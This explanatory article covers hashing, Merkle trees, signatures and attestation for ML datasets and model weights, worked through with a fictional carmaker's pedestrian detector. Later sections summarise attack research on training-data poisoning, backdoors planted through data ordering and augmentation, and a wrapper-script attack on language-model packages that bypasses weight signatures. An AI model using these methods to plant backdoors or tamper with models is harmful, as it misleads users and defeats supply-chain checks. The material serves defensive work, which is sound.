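# Cryptographic signing, hashing and attestation of datasets and model weights

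## What is protected, and the tools used to protect it

A trained machine-learning model and the data behind it are stored as files, and anyone who can write to those files may be able to change how the model behaves without being noticed. A neural network is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, and no engineer can spot edited weights by reading through them. The standard tools for this problem in software security are cryptographic hashes, digital signatures and signed records. A carmaker or an aircraft manufacturer can use them to check that a file is the same one that somebody approved earlier, and to find out who approved it. These tools do not check the quality of the approved file, so the signature on an unaltered model will verify even if the model learned from mislabelled or deliberately corrupted data.

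### A pedestrian detector, from camera to car

In this fictional example, with invented figures, a carmaker develops automatic emergency braking, which stops the car when a pedestrian steps in front of it. A neural network, the detector, finds pedestrians in the camera image. The carmaker trains it on 40 million labelled images of about 500 kilobytes each, or 20 terabytes in all. Training produces a 200 MB checkpoint, the file that holds the network's 50 million weights at four bytes each. The vehicle's computer runs faster on small whole numbers, so engineers convert every weight to 8 bits, which produces a 50 MB model. The car runs this smaller file, not the checkpoint.

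An *artifact* is any file or set of files that such a pipeline consumes or produces. The detector has several, and each can go wrong through carelessness or malice.

| Artifact | By accident | By attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw camera recordings | An upload stops halfway | Someone slips in staged scenes |
| 40 million images with labels | A script pairs labels with the wrong images | A labelling contractor marks some pedestrians as background |
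| Training code and configuration | An engineer runs last month's settings | An intruder adds a line that alters certain images |
| 200 MB checkpoint | A copy loses a block, or someone picks the wrong file | An insider edits weights between training and release |
| Test images and results | Test images leak into the training set | Someone substitutes the scores of a better model |
| 50 MB converted model | A new converter version rounds differently | A compromised converter changes chosen weights |
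| Update package on a server | The server offers it to the wrong vehicle type | An attacker replaces it |
| Copy in the vehicle's memory | Bits flip | Someone with workshop access loads another model |

Gould, Touzeau and colleagues (2020) warn in *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity Software Distribution and Dataload Cyber Recommendations Report* that aircraft software, too, can be tampered with at any stage, from when a supplier generates it, through delivery and storage, to loading on the aircraft.

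Hashes and signatures can expose the edited checkpoint or the replaced update package, but not the contractor's mislabelled dataset, which was wrong when it was created and has not changed since. The contractor's mislabelling is an example of *poisoning*, the deliberate corruption of training data or weights to change a model's behaviour. The *integrity* of a file means only that it has not changed since a stated moment, so the choice of moment matters.

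### Digests: names for exact bytes

A cryptographic hash function maps a file of any length to a short string of fixed length, called the *digest*. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the input is the 50 MB model or the whole 20 TB dataset. Identical bytes always give the same digest, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one, so the digest can be used to identify a file's exact contents.

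Strictly, many files must share each digest, since there are far more possible files than 256-bit strings. The security lies in nobody being able to find two of them. Dang (2012), in *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms*, a guideline from the US standards institute NIST, defines the properties that a hash function needs, and two of them matter for models and datasets:

- Second-preimage resistance: given an input x, it is infeasible to compute a different input x′ with hash(x′) = hash(x).
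- Collision resistance: it is infeasible to compute any two different inputs x and x′ with hash(x) = hash(x′).

Second-preimage resistance and collision resistance stop different attackers. An outsider who wants to replace the released detector needs a second preimage, which is a different file with the same digest as the existing one. A dishonest supplier needs only a collision, because he can prepare two detectors, one harmless and one harmful, and adjust both until their digests match. The carmaker tests and approves the harmless one, and the supplier ships the other under the same digest.

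That extra freedom makes collisions much easier to find. A searcher who has computed n digests can compare about n²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻ᴸ for a digest of L bits, so a match becomes likely at around 2^(L/2) attempts instead of 2^L. SHA-256 therefore has a collision resistance of 128 bits, so finding a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ operations, far more than anyone can perform. Its resistance to second preimages starts at 256 bits and falls slightly as files grow. The formula in NIST's *Hash Functions* gives about 236 bits for the 50 MB model and 218 for the dataset, if someone hashes the dataset as one stream. The older SHA-1 has a collision resistance below 80 bits, and NIST disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013.

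### Why a checksum does not stop an attacker

Engineers checked files for corruption long before they worried about forgery. One of their main tools is the cyclic redundancy code (CRC), which dates from 1957. The computer treats the file's bits as the coefficients of a long polynomial, divides that polynomial by a short fixed one, and keeps the remainder as the check value. In the widely used CRC-32, the remainder is 32 bits long.

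This works extremely well against random faults. *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms* (Koopman, Driscoll and Hall, 2015), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reports that CRC-32 detects every error of one or two flipped bits in data of up to 4,294,967,292 bits. The 50 MB model has 400 million bits, well within that limit. A cryptographic hash offers no such guarantee. It mixes bits as if at random, so in theory a single flipped bit could leave a k-bit digest unchanged, with probability 1/2ᵏ. That probability is about one in 4.3 billion for a 32-bit digest and negligible for a 256-bit one.

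But Koopman and colleagues assume that errors are random and independent, and an attacker's edits are neither. Two files of equal length have the same CRC whenever their difference is a multiple of a fixed, public polynomial. An attacker can therefore change any weights he likes, calculate how the remainder has changed, and overwrite 32 neighbouring bits with the one pattern that restores the original check value. This pattern always exists and can be found with a little linear algebra. The 32 bits could be four adjacent weights out of the 8-bit detector's 50 million, or perhaps some unused padding at the end of the file.

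According to Gould and colleagues, avionics traditionally had protection against installing accidentally corrupted software (from choosing the wrong file or from electromagnetic interference) but few defences against files crafted to pass the corruption checks. Airbus, for the A380, and Boeing, for the 787, separately developed protection that uses digital signatures.

### What a signature adds

Replacing the CRC with SHA-256 defeats the four-weights trick, provided that whoever checks the file has the correct digest. If the carmaker publishes the digest on the same server as the model, an attacker who breaks into that server can replace both, and the check will still pass. Cybergibbons' *Checksums, hashes, and security* says that a hash alone is not safe against an active attacker. For every update, the carmaker would have to deliver the new digest to each car through a channel the attacker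 cannot write to.

A digital *signature* removes that burden. The signer has a pair of mathematically related keys: only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature for given bytes, and anyone with the public key can check it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that puts one signature over a *manifest*, a list of a model's files with the digest of each. The signing operation works on a digest, not the files themselves, so signing 20 TB takes hardly more computation than hashing it. For the same reason, a signature is no stronger than the hash, and if the dishonest supplier has his two colliding detectors, a signature on one is also valid for the other.

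Now the model, its digest and the signature can all be stored on an untrusted server. The car needs an authentic copy of the public key, which works for every later update until the key changes. A signature also conveys more than a digest alone, which supports only a claim about the data's hash. The *Claimant model* from Sigsum, a project that keeps public logs of signed checksums, states that a publisher who signs a checksum claims both that the data has a certain hash and that only the publisher produced it.

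The car also needs to know whose public key it has. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, issued by an organisation called a certificate authority. According to Trillian's *Claimant Model*, a web browser makes a secure connection only if the site's certificate comes from an authority that the browser's maker has approved, and the maker can protect users by withdrawing approval from an authority that issues bad certificates.

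The key used to check a signature may itself be signed with another key, which also has to be checked. This chain ends at the *trust root*, the key or certificate that the verifier accepts without further proof. In the invented car, the factory writes the carmaker's root key into the vehicle computer. The computer uses that key to check the release team's certificate, then uses the release team's key to check the detector. The release team is the *signer identity*, the person, organisation or automated workflow to which a verified signature is attributed. If a thief signed a detector with the release team's private key, the computer would attribute that signature to the release team too.

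### The claimant model

So far the signer has vouched for little more than some bytes. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards consortium OASIS Open, wants producers to sign much richer statements. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends what it calls the claimant model, in which every signed statement has the shape "identity A asserts claim C about artifact X". Such a signed statement is an *attestation*. CoSAI sorts the claims into three kinds, here with the detector as the artifact:

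- Integrity claims: the release team asserts that the converted model has digest D.
- Provenance claims: the training system asserts that it made the checkpoint by process P from inputs I, such as this dataset and that configuration file.
- Claims about any other property: the test laboratory asserts that the detector found 99.2% of the pedestrians in test set T.

Software suppliers already make integrity and provenance claims. CoSAI adds open-ended claims because much of what people want to know about a model concerns its behaviour.

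A consumer first decides whether to trust A for this sort of claim, and then checks the signature. CoSAI says that if the signature is valid, the consumer can believe the contents, and if A turns out to have lied, the consumer trusts A less in future. A valid signature shows only that A made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, so the consumer relies entirely on A's honesty and competence for its truth.

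Trillian requires claims to be falsifiable, and assigns separate roles to the claimant, the believer who acts on the claim, the verifier who can check whether it is true, and the arbiter who acts if it is false. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* describes a fictional phone maker whose signed update carries several claims, including that the update has hash X, and that it functions correctly and has no known attack vectors. Only the phone maker's own security team can tell whether hash X belongs to a genuine release, while an outside security company can analyse the update for malware. If a thief signs a malicious update with the phone maker's stolen key, the signature is still valid, so someone has to compare the digest with the list of real releases to notice the problem.

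Anyone with the detector's file can recompute its digest. An outsider also needs the test set to check the 99.2% figure, and needs the training system's records, or the means to repeat the training, to check the provenance claim. The carmaker can sign a claim such as "the training data contains no poisoned images" as easily as any other, but it is hard to name anyone who could verify it across 40 million images.

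CoSAI is not entirely consistent about what signing achieves. It acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training process and the data. But it also writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures", and nothing in the claimant model supports that. A signed record shows which model the carmaker released, so it would help the plaintiff if that model is bad through negligence.

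Its advice on timing is sounder. A signature protects a model only between signing and checking, so producers should sign as early as they can and consumers should check as late as they can, ideally just before loading the model into memory. If the carmaker signs the checkpoint only at publication, the signature will also cover any edits an insider made after training.

### Attestation by people and by processors

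Security engineers also use "attestation" to mean *hardware attestation*, in which a processor signs a statement about the code and data loaded in a protected part of itself, using a key that its manufacturer can vouch for. The statement applies to one chip at one time. It can show, for example, that the chip has loaded a model with digest D, but not how the model scored. The test laboratory's attestation about the 99.2% is an organisation's statement about a file, and it stays the same wherever the file goes. Below, "attestation" alone means a signed statement about an artifact, and the processor's statement is always called a "hardware attestation".

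### Safety cases, and the other meaning of integrity

Makers of cars and aircraft have to justify putting a system into use. One way is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts from a top claim, such as that a car's emergency braking is acceptably safe on the roads and in the weather the carmaker specifies. It breaks this into smaller claims: that the detector finds pedestrians reliably enough, that the brakes respond in time, and that the car runs the same detector the engineers tested. Each smaller claim needs evidence and a reason why the evidence supports it.

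Signatures and digests bear most directly on the claim that the car runs the same detector that was tested. The test report gives the digest of the tested model, and the vehicle's log records that the computer verified a signature over that same digest before loading the file. This is good evidence, but it can fail. For example, if the engineers tested the 200 MB checkpoint and the car runs the 50 MB conversion, the digests differ, and the evidence no longer links the test results to the model in the car. A specific reason for doubt like this is called a *defeater*, and confidence in the safety case depends partly on how well its writers have looked for defeaters and answered them.

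Safety engineers use the word "integrity" differently. A *safety integrity level* (SIL) grades how dependable a safety function has to be, given the harm its failure could do. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, has an automotive version (ASIL) that runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. Koopman and colleagues use both senses in one report, where they write about the integrity of data and about relating the choice of error code to "functional integrity levels". The two senses are connected there because a more critical function tolerates fewer undetected bit errors. But a level belongs to a function and the work behind it, so a file does not gain one by having the right digest. For example, a bit-perfect copy of a detector that misses one in ten pedestrians will miss them too.

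## What identifies a dataset

The detector is a single file, so one SHA-256 digest identifies exactly which detector a test report is about. The training data is harder to identify because the carmaker has 40 million labelled images, adds more every week and sometimes has to remove some. Engineers may call the collection "pedestrians v7", but two teams could use that name for different files.

### The digest as the name

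*Content addressing* means storing and requesting data by its digest instead of an assigned name. A training script that requests the data with digest D can hash what it receives to check that the bytes are correct. If anyone changes a label, the changed data gets a new digest and therefore a new name, while the old name still refers to the old data. People can keep using a version name such as "v7" if a small record links it to D. That record needs a signature, because otherwise an attacker who can edit it could direct everyone to the wrong data.

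Some storage systems already name files by their hash. In *File checksums*, jwkirchenbauer, a user of the model and dataset host Hugging Face, asked for checksums to verify a large download. A staff member replied that each large file's name in storage was already its SHA-256 hash.

The digests of the files in a dataset can identify it better than the digest of its download archive. *Public Battery Field Data* (2026) downloaded 37 data releases and hashed all 7,209 files. The hosts had published checksums for 5,935 of those files and for 109 files inside archives, and every one matched. But for three of the releases, the server rebuilds the download archive on each request, and new timestamps can change the archive's digest even if every file inside is the same.

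### A Merkle tree over 40 million images

The carmaker could hash all 20 TB as one stream and use the resulting 32 bytes as the name. Anyone who wanted to check a single image would then have to read all 20 TB again. A plain list of 40 million digests solves that, but the list is 1.28 GB long. A *Merkle tree* gives a 32-byte name and also makes single images cheap to check:

1. Put the examples in a fixed order and hash each one. This gives 40 million digests, the leaves of the tree.
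2. Join neighbouring digests in pairs and hash each 64-byte pair, which gives 20 million digests.
3. Repeat. After nine rounds 78,125 digests remain, an odd number, so the tree needs a rule for the last one, such as passing it up unchanged.
4. After 26 rounds one digest remains, the *root*, which names the whole dataset.

It takes 26 rounds because 2²⁵ is about 34 million, slightly too few, and 2²⁶ is about 67 million.

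Suppose an accident investigator has the root and wants to know whether a certain image is in the dataset. The carmaker sends her the image and, for each of the 26 levels, the neighbouring digest she needs to compute the next one up. These digests take up 26 × 32 = 832 bytes. She computes each digest up to the top and compares the last one with the root. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) point out in their paper on *Sentry*, a system that authenticates models and datasets on graphics processors, that an engineer who replaces an image has to recompute only the path from that image to the root.

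Inserting an image changes far more of the tree than replacing one. A new image at the front moves every later image along by one place, so nearly all the pairs change. It is better to append new images at the end and leave a placeholder where one has been removed. How the tree handles a row with an odd number of digests also matters. Bitcoin's tree duplicates the last digest, so two different lists of transactions could have the same root, a flaw its developers had to patch in 2012.

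The tree also saves time, because the leaves of a Merkle tree can be hashed in parallel. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with over 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the algorithm. At four bytes per parameter, that is roughly 250 MB per second, so hashing 20 TB in one stream would take about 22 hours. More processors would not speed up a single stream, because SHA-256 uses the result from each block of data to process the next. With a tree, 64 processor cores could hash the leaves in about 21 minutes if the storage delivers 16 GB per second, or in nearly three hours if it delivers 2 GB per second.

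### How common tools name a version

Most teams leave the naming to a tool, and the tools differ in how firmly they tie a version's name to its bytes.

| Tool | Name of a version | Link from the name to the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Git LFS, which adds large files to the version-control system Git | Git commit | A small pointer file holds each large file's SHA-256 |
| DVC, a data-versioning tool used alongside Git | Git commit | A small file holds an MD5 digest of the file, or of a list of files |
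| lakeFS, which adds commits and branches to cloud storage | Commit identifier, itself a hash | The commit leads to a list of stored objects and their checksums |
| Delta Lake, a format for large tables | A counter: 0, 1, 2 and so on | A log lists the data files that make up each version |
| Hugging Face with its Xet storage | Git commit | The file's SHA-256, plus hashes of its pieces |
| Croissant, a standard description of a dataset | A version string that the publisher chooses | A field for the SHA-256 of each downloadable file |

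Delta Lake's version counter is convenient, but it is not a content address, because it isn't computed from the data. Someone who can write to the storage may be able to replace a data file in version 12 without changing the number, so a carmaker that uses Delta Lake should record digests separately. Git still names commits with SHA-1 by default, which is a weakness, though its developers have added a check for known collision attacks.

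DVC's use of MD5 deserves more suspicion. MD5 collisions take seconds to find on a laptop, so MD5 gives no protection against a dishonest supplier, who can make two different files with the same digest. *Trainwreck* (2023), a paper on attacks that damage image classifiers through their training data, recommends checking the data against SHA-256 or SHA-512 digests of a clean master copy. It warns that an attacker may be able to pad a poisoned file until its MD5 digest matches the original's. This slightly overstates the risk, because the attacker would need a second preimage, and nobody has published a practical way to find one for MD5.

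Xet splits files into pieces by *content-defined chunking*. Suppose the detector's labels fill a 4 GB file, and an engineer inserts one label near the beginning. If the storage system cuts the file every 64 KB from the start, the insertion shifts the bytes in every later piece, and the engineer has to upload almost 4 GB again. Content-defined chunking instead slides a small window along the file, computes a quick hash of the window at each byte, and cuts wherever the hash meets some condition, such as ending in 16 zero bits, which happens about once every 65,536 bytes. The cuts then move with the content, so the engineer uploads only a piece or two. This saves storage and bandwidth but doesn't affect the file's identity, because the edited file still has a new SHA-256.

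### Data that changes every day

A carmaker's fleet continually sends in new images, and a Merkle tree needs a fixed place for each one. A *multiset hash* works with the images in any order. It turns each image into a row of numbers and adds the rows column by column, discarding any overflow. The total is the hash, so the carmaker can update it by adding a new image's row or subtracting a removed image's row.

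Gan and Ghodsi use a multiset hash called the lattice hash, which suits training because it doesn't depend on the order of the data, and training programs shuffle their data. As batches of images reach the graphics processor, their system keeps a running sum for each data supplier. After one full pass, each sum should equal the one the supplier signed. This check comes only after the model has trained on all the data, whereas a Merkle tree lets the program check each image before using it.

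The carmaker also can no longer give a short proof that an image is in the dataset. It can subtract any image's row from the total, even if the image was never in the dataset, and present the remainder as "the sum of the others". The equation balances either way, so it doesn't prove membership.

Sums are also easier to attack than ordinary digests. In Gan and Ghodsi's version each column has 16 bits, so 65,536 copies of the same image add up to zero and can be inserted without changing the total. Recording the number of examples catches this. A better attack uses the generalised birthday algorithm that David Wagner published in 2002, which finds k items with a chosen b-bit sum in roughly k × 2^(b/(1 + log₂ k)) steps. Gan and Ghodsi's sums have 512 bits, so a dishonest supplier who contributes about a million images could replace them with a million crafted ones in around 2⁴⁴ steps. That is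 feasible, whereas a SHA-256 collision takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Facebook's published lattice hash uses 2,048-byte sums, which make this attack infeasible.

### New encodings and changed labels

If someone saves all 40 million images again at slightly lower quality, they look the same but every digest changes. This is correct, because the pixels have changed and a model trained on them will come out slightly different. But converting the images between two lossless formats also changes the digests, even though the pixels are identical. Gan and Ghodsi avoid this by hashing the decoded pixels instead of the stored file. The digest then depends on the decoder, and two JPEG decoders may round differently.

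Labels can cause the opposite problem. If they sit in a separate file and the carmaker hashes only the images, an attacker can relabel pedestrians as background without changing any digest. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) suggests signing each image together with its label, so that changing either one fails the check. An attacker can then corrupt only new data, and the defender can return to an earlier good version. Each leaf of the Merkle tree would cover an image and its label. The file that maps label 3 to "pedestrian" also needs a digest, because one edit there changes the meaning of millions of labels.

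### Datasets made of links

Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. If a domain in the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the dataset LAION-400M for $60. They tested the attack only in a local simulation, where replacing 1,000 images, about 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

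Carlini and colleagues propose publishing the SHA-256 hash of every image and discarding any download that does not match. This stops the substitution but also discards much harmless data. They had kept the original files from a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions 3M. In 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. The other 1.8 million had changed, for example because a website had resized or re-encoded them.

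Few of those changes look like attacks. The researchers searched the same dataset for domains that had changed both their owner and the appearance of their images, and found only one, where a domain squatter was serving advertisements. They also considered perceptual hashes, which give similar-looking images the same or nearly the same value. These would still match most images that had changed harmlessly, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash.

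Publishing hashes is no use if nobody checks them or if they cover the wrong thing. Two older face datasets came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. One release of LAION-5B included hashes of each image's web address and caption, which can't show whether the image itself has changed. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of the images, and the popular downloader img2dataset gained an option to check them. According to its page on PyPI, the Python package index, img2dataset also resizes images to 256 × 256 pixels by default. It therefore has to check the hashes before resizing, and the user needs new hashes for the saved files.

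Links have kept failing since. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that about 10% of links in LAION-5B were dead. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that in CommonPool, another link-based dataset, images that fail to download are on average slightly larger and show slightly more faces than those that still work, so the losses are not quite random. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a crawl of DataComp links that fetched 76.1% of the files, with 39.6% usable after checks on size and quality. These studies checked which links work, not whether hashes match, so they do not update the figure of 1.1 million out of 3.3 million.

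As a result, two groups that train on a dataset with the same name often train on different data. The copy of Conceptual 12M used in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) had 9,703,885 image-caption pairs, not 12 million. A carmaker that uses such a dataset should keep the files it downloaded, build its own Merkle tree over them, and use the root as the dataset's identifier. Hashing doesn't protect against data that was already bad when the publisher hashed it, such as the planted web comments described in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026).

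### Deleting from a frozen version

Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, a pedestrian who is recognisable in a street image can in some circumstances require the carmaker to erase her picture. If the carmaker has also promised to keep the exact training data of a released detector, it cannot fully meet both obligations.

Once the carmaker deletes even one image, nobody can recompute a digest taken over the whole 20 TB stream. With a Merkle tree, the carmaker can delete the image and keep its leaf digest as a placeholder, so anyone can still check the remaining 39,999,999 images against the old root. For future training, the carmaker publishes a new version with a new root and a signed note of which leaf it left out and why.

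The leftover digest reveals a little, because anybody who has a copy of the photo can hash it and confirm that it was in the dataset. To prevent this, the carmaker can put a random value in front of each image before hashing, and destroy that value along with the image. Once the image is gone, the carmaker can no longer repeat the original training run exactly, whatever it does with the digests.

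Removing images from a published dataset also doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded or the models they have trained, as *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of CommonPool, cautions. The maintainers of *Public Domain 12M* (2024) host the images themselves and replace a removed one with a similar image from a reserve. This keeps the dataset's size and general character steady, but the result is a new version and needs a new digest.

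### The same examples in a different order

A network does not learn from all its examples at once. It takes a small batch, adjusts its weights, and moves on to the next. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed that an attacker who controls only the order can damage the result. If θ₁ is the starting weights, η the step size and Lⱼ the error on batch j, then the weights after N batches are approximately

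θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ ∇∇Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇Lₖ(θ₁).

The first sum is the same in any order, but the second depends on the order because it combines each batch with the ones before it, and the attacker exploits that term. In practice, he trains his own small model on the same batches to estimate which examples have large errors, then sorts by error.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, where a normally trained network reached 90.5% accuracy on test images. Reordering whole batches reduced accuracy to between 78% and 80%. When they also moved images between batches, the best accuracy was 31% or lower, and it came during the first pass, while the attacker was still only watching. After that, the network did little better than guessing. Reordering batches did almost no harm on a set of news articles, so the attack's strength varies.

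They also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input switches on, using only genuine images with correct labels. The attacker picks images whose combined effect on the weights resembles that of poisoned ones. The trigger worked 91% of the time when the attacker had access to the model and 68% of the time without it, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoning with altered images.

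None of this changes the Merkle root of the stored dataset. A running sum like Gan and Ghodsi's would detect that the attacker used some images twice and others never, but it would not detect a pure change of order. To detect reordering, the carmaker can log the order. At four bytes per image, the log takes 160 MB for each pass through the data, and it can have its own digest. The carmaker can save space by instead recording the shuffling code and the random seed, the number from which that code derives the order, and recomputing the order when someone asks.

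### What else needs a digest

Code can also change the images on their way to the model. Training programs usually crop, flip or recolour images at random to make the training data more varied. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) shows how to insert a backdoor through the random parameters of these changes without altering the stored images. Sampling code could do harm more simply, for instance by rarely selecting pictures taken at night.

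So for the detector's training data, the carmaker should record digests of at least:

- each image together with its label, and the file that defines the labels;
- the lists that assign images to training and testing;
- the code that decodes, resizes, augments and samples the images, with its settings and library versions;
- the random seeds, or the log of the order in which the images were used;
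- the list of deleted examples, and the rules for building the tree.

A single signed manifest can hold all of these. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) describes extending the OpenSSF model-signing project to datasets and associated files in this way. The manifest can become part of a baseline once the carmaker approves it. A baseline is an identified set of versions that changes only through a controlled procedure.

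Official advice covers part of the list. *AI Data Security* (2025) is non-binding guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA announced it on 22 May 2025 in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* and encouraged federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

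The agencies want organisations to hash their data in storage and in transit, and to sign each dataset when they take it in. Anyone who later revises the data should sign the revision using a quantum-resistant method. Organisations should keep the data's history in a signed, append-only record, though the agencies accept that older material may need deleting. Before each training run, the training team should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the whole database.

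For datasets made of links, the agencies adopt the remedy of Carlini and colleagues, in which publishers attach a hash to every item and users discard any item that doesn't match its hash. Applied to Conceptual Captions 3M in 2023, that rule would have made a user discard 1.8 million of the 2.9 million images still online. The agencies also ask publishers to re-download the items at their own links periodically, inspect any that have changed, and remove them or flag them for review. If publishers also issued new hashes for the harmless changes, users would lose far fewer images, but someone would have to pay for inspecting millions of them.

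Under the guidance, organisations that keep an augmented image, such as a cropped or flipped one, should store it as a new entry and document the change. Training programs often make such changes in memory and discard the result, as in the augmentation attack. For that case, and for the order of the examples, the guidance gives the carmaker only general advice to secure its training pipeline against tampering.

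## What a model signature covers

To find a pedestrian, the program that runs the detector needs its 50 MB of weights, the file that maps label 3 to "pedestrian", the settings for scaling the camera image, and the confidence above which a detection counts. If a carmaker signs only the weights, someone could change any of the others without invalidating the signature.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) that covers the whole set. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable release of the format's software library on 4 April 2025, and version 1.0 of the specification dates from the same month. The newest library release listed in May 2026 was version 1.1.1, from 10 October 2025. Its page, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still labels the library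 as alpha software.

### From file digests to a signature file

The library builds a signature in five steps:

1. It hashes every file in the model's folder, for example with SHA-256.
2. It writes the manifest as an *in-toto statement*. In-toto is a general format for claims about software. A statement has a subject, which identifies files by name and digest, and a predicate, which holds any further claims about them. A third field, the predicate type, identifies the kind of claim.
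3. It puts the statement in a DSSE envelope (short for Dead Simple Signing Envelope) and signs it.
4. It adds the certificate or key information that a verifier will need. The result is a *Sigstore bundle*, named after Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software.
5. It saves the bundle as a separate text file. This is a *detached* signature, because the model's own files stay as they were.

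For the detector, the statement might look like this, with simplified fields and invented, shortened digests:

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto statement, version 1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "detector-int8.onnx", "digest": { "sha256": "9f2c...71e0" } },
    { "name": "labels.json",        "digest": { "sha256": "41d7...a30b" } },
    { "name": "preprocess.json",    "digest": { "sha256": "c85e...19f4" } },
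    { "name": "thresholds.json",    "digest": { "sha256": "07ab...d562" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "model signature, version 1.0",
  "predicate": { ... }
}
```

The envelope solves a small but awkward problem. Two programs can write this statement with different spacing, and although the meaning is the same, the bytes differ and so would the signature. DSSE therefore stores the statement as one encoded block and signs this string, with spaces between the parts:

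"DSSEv1", length of type, type, length of statement, statement

The verifier checks the signature over those exact bytes before interpreting them. Because the string includes the type and both lengths, an attacker can't pass off a signed document of one kind as another, or move the boundary between the two fields.

CoSAI recommends this combination mostly because it is simple. It considered other manifest formats, including SPDX, which lists software components, and found that they do more than a signature needs. It prefers a detached file because a signature stored inside the model would need a new extension for every model format. The bundle can hold Sigstore's short-lived certificates or ordinary long-lived ones, so a carmaker that already stores its signing keys in a hardware device can keep using them.

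### How a verifier checks it

The user must first specify whose signature to accept by supplying a public key, a root certificate, or an identity and the service that verifies it. The library has no default because any default would mean trusting a signer the user hasn't chosen. It then checks the signature in the bundle. If the signature is valid, the library hashes the files on disk, builds a second manifest from the hashes, and compares it with the signed one. It checks the signature first because an attacker who edits a weight can also write a manifest that matches the edit.

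CoSAI wants organisations to apply their own policies as well as checking signatures. For example, a company might refuse models in Python's pickle format even if their signatures are valid, because loading a pickle file can run code.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* demonstrates signature verification on DashCamNet, a model for dashboard-camera images. The user downloads the model and its signature, then fetches NVIDIA's public certificate and uses it to check the signature. But the certificate comes from NVIDIA's catalogue service, so an attacker who controls that service could replace the certificate, model and signature together. A carmaker should fetch the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep its own copy.

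### One signature over many files

The carmaker could sign each of the detector's four files separately, but then an attacker could mix files from different releases. Suppose label 3 means "cyclist" in release 7 and "pedestrian" in release 8. The attacker puts the old label file with the new weights. Both files pass because the release team signed both, and the car treats pedestrians as cyclists. With a single signature over the manifest, the check fails because the old label file's digest doesn't match the one in the manifest.

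CoSAI also suggests computing one root digest over the manifest. A test report can then refer to the entire model, including its settings, by that single value.

CoSAI considers one hash over all the files sufficient for a small model. Larger models need a digest per file, so that a computer can hash several files at once, and the very largest need digests for parts of files, called shards. The library supports both whole files and shards. A 140 GB file cut into 1 GB shards would need 140 digests, or 4,480 bytes. Each entry must also record where its shard begins and ends, or an attacker could rearrange the shards.

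Separate digests also let users check only some of a model's files. A model hub may offer the same weights in several formats, and a user who loads one has no reason to download and hash the others. CoSAI mentions this advantage but also writes that a signature is valid only if all components match. A tool that permits partial checks should at least record which files it checked.

A file added after signing appears in the second manifest but not in the signed one, so a full comparison fails. CoSAI advises hubs to consider rejecting models with such files. This strictness is worthwhile because some programs load whatever they find in a folder. For example, if the detector's software looks for an optional file of overrides, an attacker can add that file without changing the four signed ones.

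By default, the library ignores the files and folders that Git creates. It also has to ignore the signature file, which can't contain its own digest. The check still passes if someone changes the contents of an ignored path, so the program that runs the model should never read from one.

### Signing the weights is not enough

The hardest decision for a signer is which files count as the model. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, show what can happen if the signer counts only the weights. They studied language models, some of which also handle images. Such a model usually comes with a wrapper script that builds the prompt and formats the answer, and a metadata file that holds the script's settings.

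In their attack, a dishonest developer takes a sound model, changes the wrapper and the metadata, and re-uploads the package as if it were an official release. The wrapper alters the model's answers after the model produces them, but only when the two changed files match, so a reviewer who inspects either file alone sees little wrong. Versions of the attack that relied on a single file were easy to spot. The attack leaves the weights, training data and prompts unchanged, so a signature over the weights remains valid.

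The wrapper was tested on fifteen open and closed models. It edits finished text and hardly depends on which model wrote it, so testing that many adds less evidence than it seems to. The demonstrated changes were mild, such as adding a banner to the output. The important result is that someone can control what users see without touching the part that publishers usually protect.

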